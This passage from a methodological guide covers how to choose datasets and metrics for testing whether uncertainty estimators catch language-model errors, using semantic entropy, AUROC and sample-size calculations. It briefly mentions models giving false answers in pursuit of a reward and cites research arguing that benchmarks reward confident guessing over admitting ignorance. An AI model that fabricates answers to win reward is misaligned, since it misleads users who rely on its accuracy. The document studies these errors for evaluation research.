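| Passage names the founders but gives no date | The passage doesn't say | 1998 ten times | 0 |

The answers without a passage show that the model can recall the date, so its right answer with the accurate passage doesn't show whether it can read. With the altered passage, the model usually answers from memory, and the higher semantic entropy correctly signals an error. With the date removed, the model again answers from memory, but the entropy is zero and doesn't signal the error. "1998" is the true date, but it is wrong as an answer about the passage because the passage no longer gives the date.

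When the question is about a small company the model has never come across, the model might give ten different years without a passage, for an entropy of 2.30. If it then gives the right year ten times with the accurate passage, it must have read the year from the passage. Comparing answers with and without the passage is therefore most informative for unfamiliar facts. Changing the year in the passage adds little here, because the model doesn't remember a year for the new one to contradict, so contradictory passages are useful only for facts the model knows.

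## Do the wrong answers come from uncertainty?

A dataset can penalize an estimator for an accurate uncertainty score even when the reference answers and grading are perfect. This happens when a model consistently repeats a popular myth, so it is wrong with low uncertainty, or when its samples are spread over three good answers to a question, so it is right with high uncertainty.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

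Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked for its target, a model given the same prompt sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. The wrong answer is a confabulation because whether it appears depends on chance. If seven of ten samples name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.61, which is a useful sign that the answer is unreliable.

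TruthfulQA includes a question about waking a sleepwalker. A model that has learned the myth that this is dangerous may repeat it in all ten samples. This consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as for a fact the model has learned well, so an estimator that measures only disagreement between samples cannot distinguish the error from a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute consistent errors to false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and models giving false answers in pursuit of a reward. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only adding to the model's knowledge can remove them.

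### When the lower bound holds

Farquhar and colleagues' tests count both kinds of error, so they treat their AUROCs as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. A short formula shows what this assumes. Let c be the share of wrong answers that are confabulations, and suppose the rest are consistent errors. Every pair in the AUROC contains exactly one wrong answer, so:

AUROC for all errors = c × AUROC for confabulations + (1 − c) × AUROC for consistent errors

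The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two. It is therefore a lower bound on the AUROC for confabulations as long as the estimator does worse on consistent errors, which semantic entropy almost has to. If c were 0.8 and the AUROC for consistent errors were 0.40, the reported average of 0.790 would imply 0.89 for confabulations. (An AUROC below 0.5 is plausible for consistent errors, because their entropy is close to zero while some right answers vary a little.)

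The formula also assumes that every answer marked wrong is wrong. Suppose 100 answers are marked wrong. Eighty are confabulations, on which the estimator has an AUROC of 0.75, and five are consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.40. The other 15 are good answers to ambiguous questions for which the dataset records only one answer. The model's samples vary a lot on such questions, so the AUROC for those 15 might be 0.95. The overall AUROC is then 0.76, slightly above the 0.75 for confabulations, so the lower bound no longer holds.

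Semantic entropy beat the classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained, even though the classifier could in principle also detect errors other than confabulations. They take this as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of errors. This is fairly weak evidence, since the classifier may have been poor. Counting how many errors repeat would settle the question more directly.

The bound is also little reassurance to people who rely on the system, because they encounter every kind of error, and the consistent errors get the lowest uncertainty scores.

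### Consistency across prompts

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measures how often models change their answers when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. It tests 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one medical question, a pregnant woman has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version of the same model always chose tetracycline, which, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish inconsistent answers like the first model's from a consistent error like the second's.

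The table gives some of their results. A question counts as changeable if at least one version of the prompt leads to a different choice.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA changeable | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 23% | 23% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 17% | 35% | 31% |

The two Llama models are equally accurate on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but the older one changes its answers about twice as often. Ganesh and colleagues also sorted the errors by stability, counting an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as you'd expect from a dataset built around misconceptions, but Med-HALT had many more unstable errors.

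Some of this contrast may come from the method. The researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA but the answer options for Med-HALT, and shuffling the options may well affect a model more. The models are also old, and choosing between fixed options differs from writing an answer freely.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detection scores, including perplexity and entropy. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and those of stable and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers across the 16 models, but all four differed between stable and unstable ones. They conclude that such techniques detect consistency rather than correctness. That fits the TruthfulQA results well, but it is too strong for Med-HALT and the Wikipedia-based Wiki-FACTOR, where three of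 the four scores also differed between right and wrong answers. The tests only show whether averages differ, so they can't replace an AUROC.

Adding retrieved documents made the models more accurate, but it also made some stable errors unstable. Different wordings of a question often retrieved different documents, which led to different answers. A study of open-book questions should therefore keep the passages fixed while resampling answers. Otherwise, the variation may come from the search system.

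### Right answers that vary

A model can look uncertain without being wrong, as with the question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers to it, one giving only the year and two giving the full date. The year-only answer goes in a separate group because the year doesn't imply the full date. The semantic entropy calculated from those three answers alone is 0.64, but it would be zero if they were all in one group.

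Asking "In what year" would reduce the problem, because the day would then not matter. But a looser rule for grouping answers could merge a right answer with a wrong one, which hides uncertainty that the estimator should have detected. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the grouping treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question asked which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

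Other questions have several answers because they have several meanings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes the example "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from the question or the data. Uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge is called epistemic.

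The effect on the AUROC depends on the reference answers. Suppose the model's samples are split evenly between granite and mafic rock, so the entropy is high. If the dataset records only granite, a reply of "mafic rock" is marked wrong and has a high uncertainty score, which raises the AUROC undeservedly. If the dataset accepts both, the same reply is marked right but still has a high score, which lowers the AUROC. Adding the missing reference answer corrects the marking but doesn't remove the mismatch between uncertainty and error.

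Varied answers aren't a reliable sign of ambiguity either. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that two readings of a question can lead to the same answer, and that answers can vary under a single reading. "Where were the 2012 Games held?" could refer to the Olympics or the Paralympics, but the answer is London for both.

### Experiments on questions with several answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) make the most controlled comparison in *Why Don't You Know?* They built 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 to rewrite questions and people to check the rewrites. The first question in each set has a single right answer. The second has several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. In a set about the Civil War,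 the first question might be "Which faction fought for Charles I?" and the third might be "Which faction fought for him?"

The researchers ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and used GPT-5 as the judge. For the underspecified questions, a response counted as correct only if it asked for clarification. The table shows the PRR of five methods, averaged over the models. These PRRs exclude rejection rates above 75%, so they aren't comparable with PRRs that cover the whole range.

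| Method | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |

All 16 methods did worse in both of the other conditions, and their ranking changed. Semantic density ranked first on single-answer questions but eleventh when several answers were valid. The model's stated confidence fell from second place to last, and semantic entropy rose from sixth to first.

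Goloburda and colleagues describe the two problems as opposite failures. When "the Royalists" and "the Parliamentarians" are both correct, the model splits its probability between them, so a right answer can get a high uncertainty score. When the question is underspecified, the model may confidently answer just one reading of it, so a wrong answer gets a low score.

These causes may not explain all of the drop. A question with several acceptable answers is probably easier, so the errors that remain may be of a different kind. Still, the three questions in each set share a subject and a source, which rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between datasets such as TriviaQA and CoQA.

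Ordinary datasets contain ambiguous questions too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share in TriviaQA at about 16%, which would be 64 in a sample of 400. They cite over 50% for AmbigQA, which adds alternative answers to Google questions from the same source as NQ-Open. They tested six uncertainty methods on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all the methods predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On ambiguous ones, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was high or low.

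They then trained error predictors that also used information about ambiguity, and the PRR of some methods rose by more than 10 points on standard datasets. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, marked the answers. It may have trouble with questions that have several answers, so part of the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous questions could be due to marking errors.

High entropy is not a reliable sign that a question is ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA. Removing the questions with the highest entropy would also remove many real confabulations. People or a separate language model should label the ambiguous questions without seeing the uncertainty scores, and the study should report results with and without those questions.

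### What to do with a refusal

A model that replies "I don't know" has neither answered correctly nor stated anything false. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, while Agnimo and colleagues leave them out when they score PreciseWikiQA. The ten invented results below show how much this choice can matter.

| Result | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|
| Five right answers | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
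| Three wrong answers | 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 |
| Two refusals | 0.02, 0.15 |

The refusals have low scores because the model declines in nearly every sample, so the samples agree. If the researcher drops the refusals, 15 pairs of a wrong and a right answer remain, and the estimator puts 14 in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.93. If the researcher counts them as errors, there are 25 pairs, the estimator puts only 16 in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.64. The error rate rises from 37.5% to 50%.

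Counting refusals as errors can also raise the AUROC. If the model refused in some samples and guessed in others, both refusals might have scores of 0.95, and the AUROC would rise to 0.96. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers can't tell how much it depends on refusals.

Agnimo and colleagues excluded PreciseWikiQA responses in which the model abstained, which removed 233 of 2,000 responses for Llama 2 7B but only 45 for Mistral 7B. Counting abstentions as errors would have affected Llama far more, since they would have made up about 12% of its errors and about 3% of Mistral's.

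They test refusals separately with NonExistentRefusal, a task about nonexistent things. There, a refusal with a low uncertainty score helps the estimator, but it would hurt under Janiak and colleagues' rule. Both rules are defensible, because declining is the only good response to a question about something that doesn't exist but a disappointing response to a question with a known answer. Pooling both kinds of question under one rule would make the AUROC very hard to interpret.

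NonExistentRefusal doesn't check whether each statement in a response is false. Some models also give few right responses. Llama 2 7B gave only 72 in 2,000, so a middling AUROC would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. Llama 2 13B gave 335, which allows a more precise estimate.

### Tests that reward guessing

How a test scores refusals may also influence how models behave. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with even a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining.

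They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

An answer's average score is above zero only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points and the same answer averages −1, so declining is better.

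The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to establish how far test scores shape the training of commercial models. If the argument is right, it also matters for uncertainty studies. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Semantic entropy easily detects guesses that vary like this. A model that learns to decline such questions will make fewer of these guesses, and a larger share of its remaining errors may be consistent across attempts. An estimator's AUROC could then fall simply because the model has improved.

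### Resampling the wrong answers

You can estimate a dataset's mix of errors by asking the questions again:

1. Take about 100 of the model's wrong answers at random. Check the marks by hand, and set aside refusals and ambiguous questions.
2. Ask each question ten more times, with the same prompt and the same amount of randomness as for the uncertainty scores.
3. Count how many of the new answers repeat the original wrong answer in meaning, and how many are right.

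Invented results for 100 wrong answers might look like this:

| New answers that repeat the original error | Number of wrong answers | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 55 | Confabulation |
| 4 to 7 | 20 | Unclear |
| 8 to 10 | 25 | Consistent error |

The estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a dataset full of misconceptions from one full of guesses. The cutoffs are arbitrary, so it's better to publish the whole distribution of counts.

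Counting right answers helps with the middle row. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. Each wrong number may recur only about half the time, which resembles the sotorasib case, but the sotorasib samples include the right answer. The counting error looks more like a systematic failure, with some randomness in which wrong number the model gives.

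When sampling uses almost no randomness, nearly every error repeats and looks consistent. It is also worth repeating the check with a few rewordings of each question, because an answer that is stable under one prompt can change under another.

Semantic entropy and this check both measure variation between samples, so semantic entropy is almost guaranteed to have a high AUROC on the errors that vary, even with new samples. The check is therefore best used to describe the dataset. It can also explain why results differ between datasets. For example, if an estimator has an AUROC of 0.90 on confabulations and 0.45 on consistent errors, its overall AUROC is 0.81 on a dataset where 80% of the errors are confabulations and the rest are consistent. On a dataset where only 40% are confabulations, its overall AUROC is 0.63, even though it detects each kind of error equally well in both datasets.

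Right answers should be resampled too. If a right answer recurs in only three of ten new samples, the model may have guessed, or the question may have several valid answers.

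## Choosing datasets for a study, step by step

Suppose a team has built an uncertainty estimator and wants to claim that it detects missing factual knowledge in a current model. The procedure below combines checks that several research groups have used separately, rather than following any single paper. It starts with the checks that take the least effort.

1. State the claim precisely.
2. Rule out datasets that test something else.
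3. Run about 200 questions from each dataset that remains.
4. Measure the error rate and count the refusals.
5. Check the marks by hand.
6. Test answer length as a predictor of errors, and resample the wrong answers.
7. Fix the datasets and the correctness function, and only then compare estimators.

All the team's results below are invented.

### What the claim rules out

"Detects missing knowledge" is too vague to test. The team rewrites it as "When this model answers short factual questions without a search tool, our estimator is better than semantic entropy at ranking the model's wrong answers as more uncertain than its right ones." The team also decides that a lead of less than 0.05 in AUROC is too small to matter.

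The next table compares six well-known datasets.

| Dataset | Marking | Required length | Source of the answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Easy with an LLM judge, apart from some faulty references | A name or short phrase | Memory | Current models make too few errors |
| SimpleQA Verified | Easy, with accepted ranges for numbers | A name, date or number | Memory | Its builders favoured questions that earlier models failed |
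| CoQA | Fairly easy | Usually a word or short phrase | Supplied passage | Few errors, and those mostly concern reading |
| RAGTruth | Slow, because people have to annotate each new response | Usually several sentences | Supplied text | Its labels apply only to responses from 2023 models |
| LongWiki | Hard, because each claim needs checking | A paragraph | Memory | Its overall mark penalizes short, accurate responses |
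| TruthfulQA | Moderate, with some wrong reference answers | Usually a sentence | Memory | Many errors are repeated myths, and the questions have leaked into training data |

CoQA and RAGTruth supply the text that contains the answer, so they don't fit the claim. LongWiki is also out because its questions need paragraph-length answers. TruthfulQA is closer, but a model that repeats a myth has learned something false, which is different from lacking a fact. That leaves TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. The team also includes PreciseWikiQA because it can be used to generate new questions.

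Some questions in a suitable dataset may still test the wrong thing. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) labels 3.7% of its questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps. One question is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model could recall both birth dates correctly but subtract them wrongly. The team will report results with and without the questions that have either label.

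### A pilot of 200 questions

The team draws 200 random questions from each of the three datasets and switches off the model's search tool. Switching off search is essential for SimpleQA Verified because Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on it with tools.

| Pilot result | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | PreciseWikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 191 | 104 | 130 |
| Marked wrong | 8 | 86 | 60 |
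| Declined | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Marked wrong, but right on a hand check | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Real errors | 4 | 81 | 56 |
| AUROC of answer length | Too few errors | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Real errors that mostly repeat | 3 | 20 | 14 |

**Error rate and refusals.** The real error rate on TriviaQA is 2%, but with only four errors it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The other two datasets produce plenty of errors, and the model rarely declines to answer. A model that declined more often would make fewer errors. In Haas and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. Their accuracies imply about 436 wrong answers for Gemini and 163 for Claude.

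A prompt can tell the model not to decline. The research organization Epoch AI added such an instruction to its runs on 27 August 2026 and retired its earlier scores, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In this study, the instruction would help by turning refusals into guesses, which a good estimator should flag. However, the results would then describe a model that has to answer, while most deployed models can decline.

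**Marks.** Two people read all the answers marked wrong and a sample of those marked right. Numbers need particular care. In one of Haas and colleagues' examples, the reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, and the original judge prompt marked it wrong. The researchers then added an acceptable range to such references, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted.)

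The team uses the same ranges when it groups answers for semantic entropy. Otherwise, ten slightly different but acceptable visitor numbers would form ten groups.

**Length and resampling.** Answer length barely predicts errors in this pilot. If its AUROC had been 0.75, the team would have asked for shorter answers and rerun the pilot. About a quarter of the errors on each of the two harder datasets mostly repeat when the model is resampled, so semantic entropy has a fair chance of detecting the rest.

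Evidence from older models also suggests that sampling is informative on questions like these. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the original SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and asked models each question 100 times. Every model they tested was more accurate on questions where its most common answer came up more often.

This team's claim calls for one more check, so the team repeats the 81 SimpleQA Verified questions the model got wrong, each with a web page that contains the answer. The model now gets 74 right, so those 74 errors probably came from a fact it lacked or couldn't recall. The other seven may come from misreading the question or the page.

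### How many questions the comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. They were studying how well radiologists distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones, but the arithmetic is the same for wrong and right answers. With W wrong answers, R right answers and a true AUROC of θ, it is:

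SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (W − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (R − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (W × R)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both score above one random right answer. Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong answer scores above two random right ones. Before a study, nobody knows either value, so Hanley and McNeil suggest an approximation that depends only on θ:

Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ)

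For a true AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 1,000 questions and a 50% error rate, W and R are both 500. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 13.31 and 35.48, which add up to 48.95. Dividing by W × R, which is 250,000, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.014. At a 5% error rate, W is 50 and R is 950, and the same steps give 0.038.

| Error rate on 1,000 questions | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
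|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.014 | ±0.03 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.020 | ±0.04 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.027 | ±0.05 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.038 | ±0.07 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.060 | ±0.12 |

When errors are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of errors. With 50 wrong answers, the standard error would still be 0.038 even with a million right ones. A team would need about 7,400 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.014 if 5% of the answers are wrong.

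The team sets aside its pilot questions, which leaves 800 from SimpleQA Verified. At the pilot's rates, these should yield about 324 wrong answers and 436 right ones, giving a standard error of 0.017. The team also plans to generate 2,000 new PreciseWikiQA questions, which should give a standard error of 0.012.

The claim compares two estimators, so the uncertainty of the difference matters more. According to Hanley and McNeil's sample-size table, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 565 wrong and 565 right answers for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80. They warn that the table assumes a separate set of cases for each method. Here both estimators score the same answers, so an unusually easy batch of questions tends to help both, and the difference between their AUROCs varies less.

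Their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs, the standard error of their difference is:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If both standard errors are 0.017, the standard error of the difference is 0.024 when r is 0 and 0.017 when r is 0.5. A lead of 0.05 on SimpleQA Verified would then be two to three standard errors. The team doesn't need to know r, because it can use the same paired resampling as Agnimo and colleagues.

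TriviaQA fails because half the answers marked wrong in the pilot were right. If those marking mistakes were unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.65. The full test set would have enough real errors, roughly 226 at a 2% error rate, for a standard error of 0.018. But fixing the marks would mean checking about 450 answers by hand, and the team prefers to spend that time on PreciseWikiQA.

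### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The team would badly distort the result if it made a harder test by running TriviaQA once and keeping only the questions the model got wrong. If it used the original answers, all of them would be wrong, so it couldn't calculate an AUROC. If it asked the questions again, the right answers would mostly be lucky guesses.

The following example has three kinds of question. The estimator gives a high uncertainty score only when the model's answers vary.

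| Kind of question | Uncertainty score | All questions | Wrong on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always answers correctly | Low | 500 | 0 |
| The model is right half the time | High | 400 | 200 |
| The model always repeats the same error | Low | 100 | 100 |
| **AUROC on new answers** | | **0.69** | **0.25** |

The first filter removes every fact the model knows well. When the team asks the remaining 300 questions again, the model answers about 100 correctly, all of them from the middle row. These correct answers have high uncertainty scores, while half of the wrong answers have low scores. The AUROC falls far below chance, although neither the model nor the estimator has changed.

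Filtering with other models is milder but common. Wei and colleagues had question writers check four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and continue with a question only if at least one was wrong. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all failed. At the end, they removed questions that all the leading models answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another closed-book set, FACTS Parametric, built from questions that interest many users and filtered to keep those that are still hard for models.

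Such filters probably affect some models more than others. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored significantly lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA. GPT-4o was one of the models used in the filter, and another was made by the developer of the two Claude models. But the newer Gemini models showed no significant drop, so sharing a developer with a filtering model can't be the whole explanation.

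Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, in line with Wei and colleagues' estimate for SimpleQA, and a model answers 5% of the other 970 incorrectly. Keeping only the questions marked wrong leaves about 79, of which 30, or 38%, have wrong references. Haas and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions with conflicting sources before the final filter.

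The team keeps SimpleQA Verified because the team's model played no part in the filtering and comes from a different developer. PreciseWikiQA is useful alongside it because its builders didn't select questions based on whether models got them wrong. If the two datasets give different results, the filter is one possible reason. A team that needs harder questions can choose ones about rarer subjects, since it can measure rarity without looking at any model's answers.

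### Decisions to make before comparing estimators

Before calculating any AUROC for its estimator or a rival, the team writes down:

- the two datasets, the version of each and the number of questions
- the exact prompts and the model's settings
- the judge model, its prompt and the acceptable ranges for numbers
- how it will treat refusals, including answers that name several candidates without choosing one
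- the rival estimators and the smallest lead that would matter

Leaving the choice of correctness function open would be especially risky. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable function for each method, even answer length ranked in the top three in 56% of tests, up from 31%.

The team leaves the pilot questions out of the final test because it adjusted its marking while looking at them. If a problem appears later, such as a judge that rejects foreign spellings of names, the team can still fix it, but should then re-mark every answer and publish the results from before and after the fix.

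### Unsupported statements in summaries

Suppose the team instead wants to claim that its estimator detects unsupported statements in summaries. SimpleQA Verified can't test this claim because it supplies no source text. The team needs documents, summaries of them by the current model, and people to check the summaries against the documents.

RAGTruth has the right kind of task, but its responses come from older models. Agnimo and colleagues wanted to keep its human labels, so they fed each response back through the model that had written it to recover the token probabilities. This limited them to three small models from 2023. A team testing a current model can reuse RAGTruth's annotation rules, and Chen and colleagues' list of seven properties is a useful checklist for the rest of the design.

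The team collects 200 recent news articles and has the model summarize each in about six sentences. Annotators label all 1,200 sentences, using a separate label for additions that are true but absent from the article. The uncertainty estimator also has to score individual sentences, and the team reports sentence length as a baseline.

If 5% of the sentences are unsupported, there will be 60 errors, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.035. The true standard error is probably higher because the formula treats sentences from the same summary as independent. A pilot of 30 summaries would show whether the error rate is at least 5%. If it isn't, the team should look for harder articles, such as those with several conflicting accounts.

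Agnimo and colleagues found that, on RAGTruth, estimators ranked very similarly for statements that contradicted the source and statements that merely lacked support. This is some reassurance about mixing the two types of error. But the best estimator sometimes differed between them, so the team should still label them separately.

### False claims in biographies

If the claim is about biographies, the model again answers from memory, but short questions are not enough to test the claim. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. The team has to generate biographies with the current model, because FactualBio and HalluEntity contain only text from older models.

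LongWiki's method of splitting and checking claims is a good starting point. The team uses the mark on each claim and discards the overall score, F1@32. It also picks people ranging from famous to obscure, since LongWiki leaves out the rarer subjects. In Agnimo and colleagues' test on LongWiki, the choice of judge mattered less for ranking estimators than for measuring error rates. A different judge flagged fewer responses as hallucinated, but the comparison of estimators hardly changed.

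Checking many claims about a few people is a poor use of the annotators' time. Suppose the correlation between claims in the same biography is 0.3 and the budget allows 2,000 claims. The correction for linked claims gives:

| People | Claims checked per person | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 299 |
| 200 | 10 | 541 |
| 400 | 5 | 909 |

The team therefore generates 400 biographies and checks five claims from each, chosen at random because the first five are likely to be the best-known facts.

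### Results for each dataset before any average

Back in the study of missing knowledge, a reviewer asks the team to add RAGTruth "for completeness". The team runs an older model on all three datasets so that it can use RAGTruth's labels, and gets these AUROCs:

| Dataset | The team's estimator | Rival estimator |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| RAGTruth | 0.50 | 0.68 |
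| **Average** | **0.69** | **0.72** |

The rival has the higher average because its lead of 0.18 on the reading task outweighs its smaller deficits on the two recall tasks, which test missing knowledge. It is the better choice for a system that answers questions from documents. But a reader who saw only the average in the last row would also choose it for closed-book questions, where the team's estimator did better.

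Averages in real studies can hide the same kind of variation. Agnimo and colleagues found that sequence probability and AttentionScore had some of the highest mean AUROCs across their 12 combinations of dataset and model, but the two methods' ranks varied a lot between combinations. The researchers take this as a sign that a few very good results raised the averages.

The team should therefore report the AUROC, error rate and number of wrong answers for each dataset first. If it also wants an average, it should decide beforehand which datasets to include, and choose only those that test the same claim. Here those are SimpleQA Verified and PreciseWikiQA, which give an average AUROC of 0.79 for the team's estimator and 0.745 for the rival. The lead of 0.045 is just below the 0.05 that the team had set as the smallest worthwhile lead, so the results for this older model don't support the claim.
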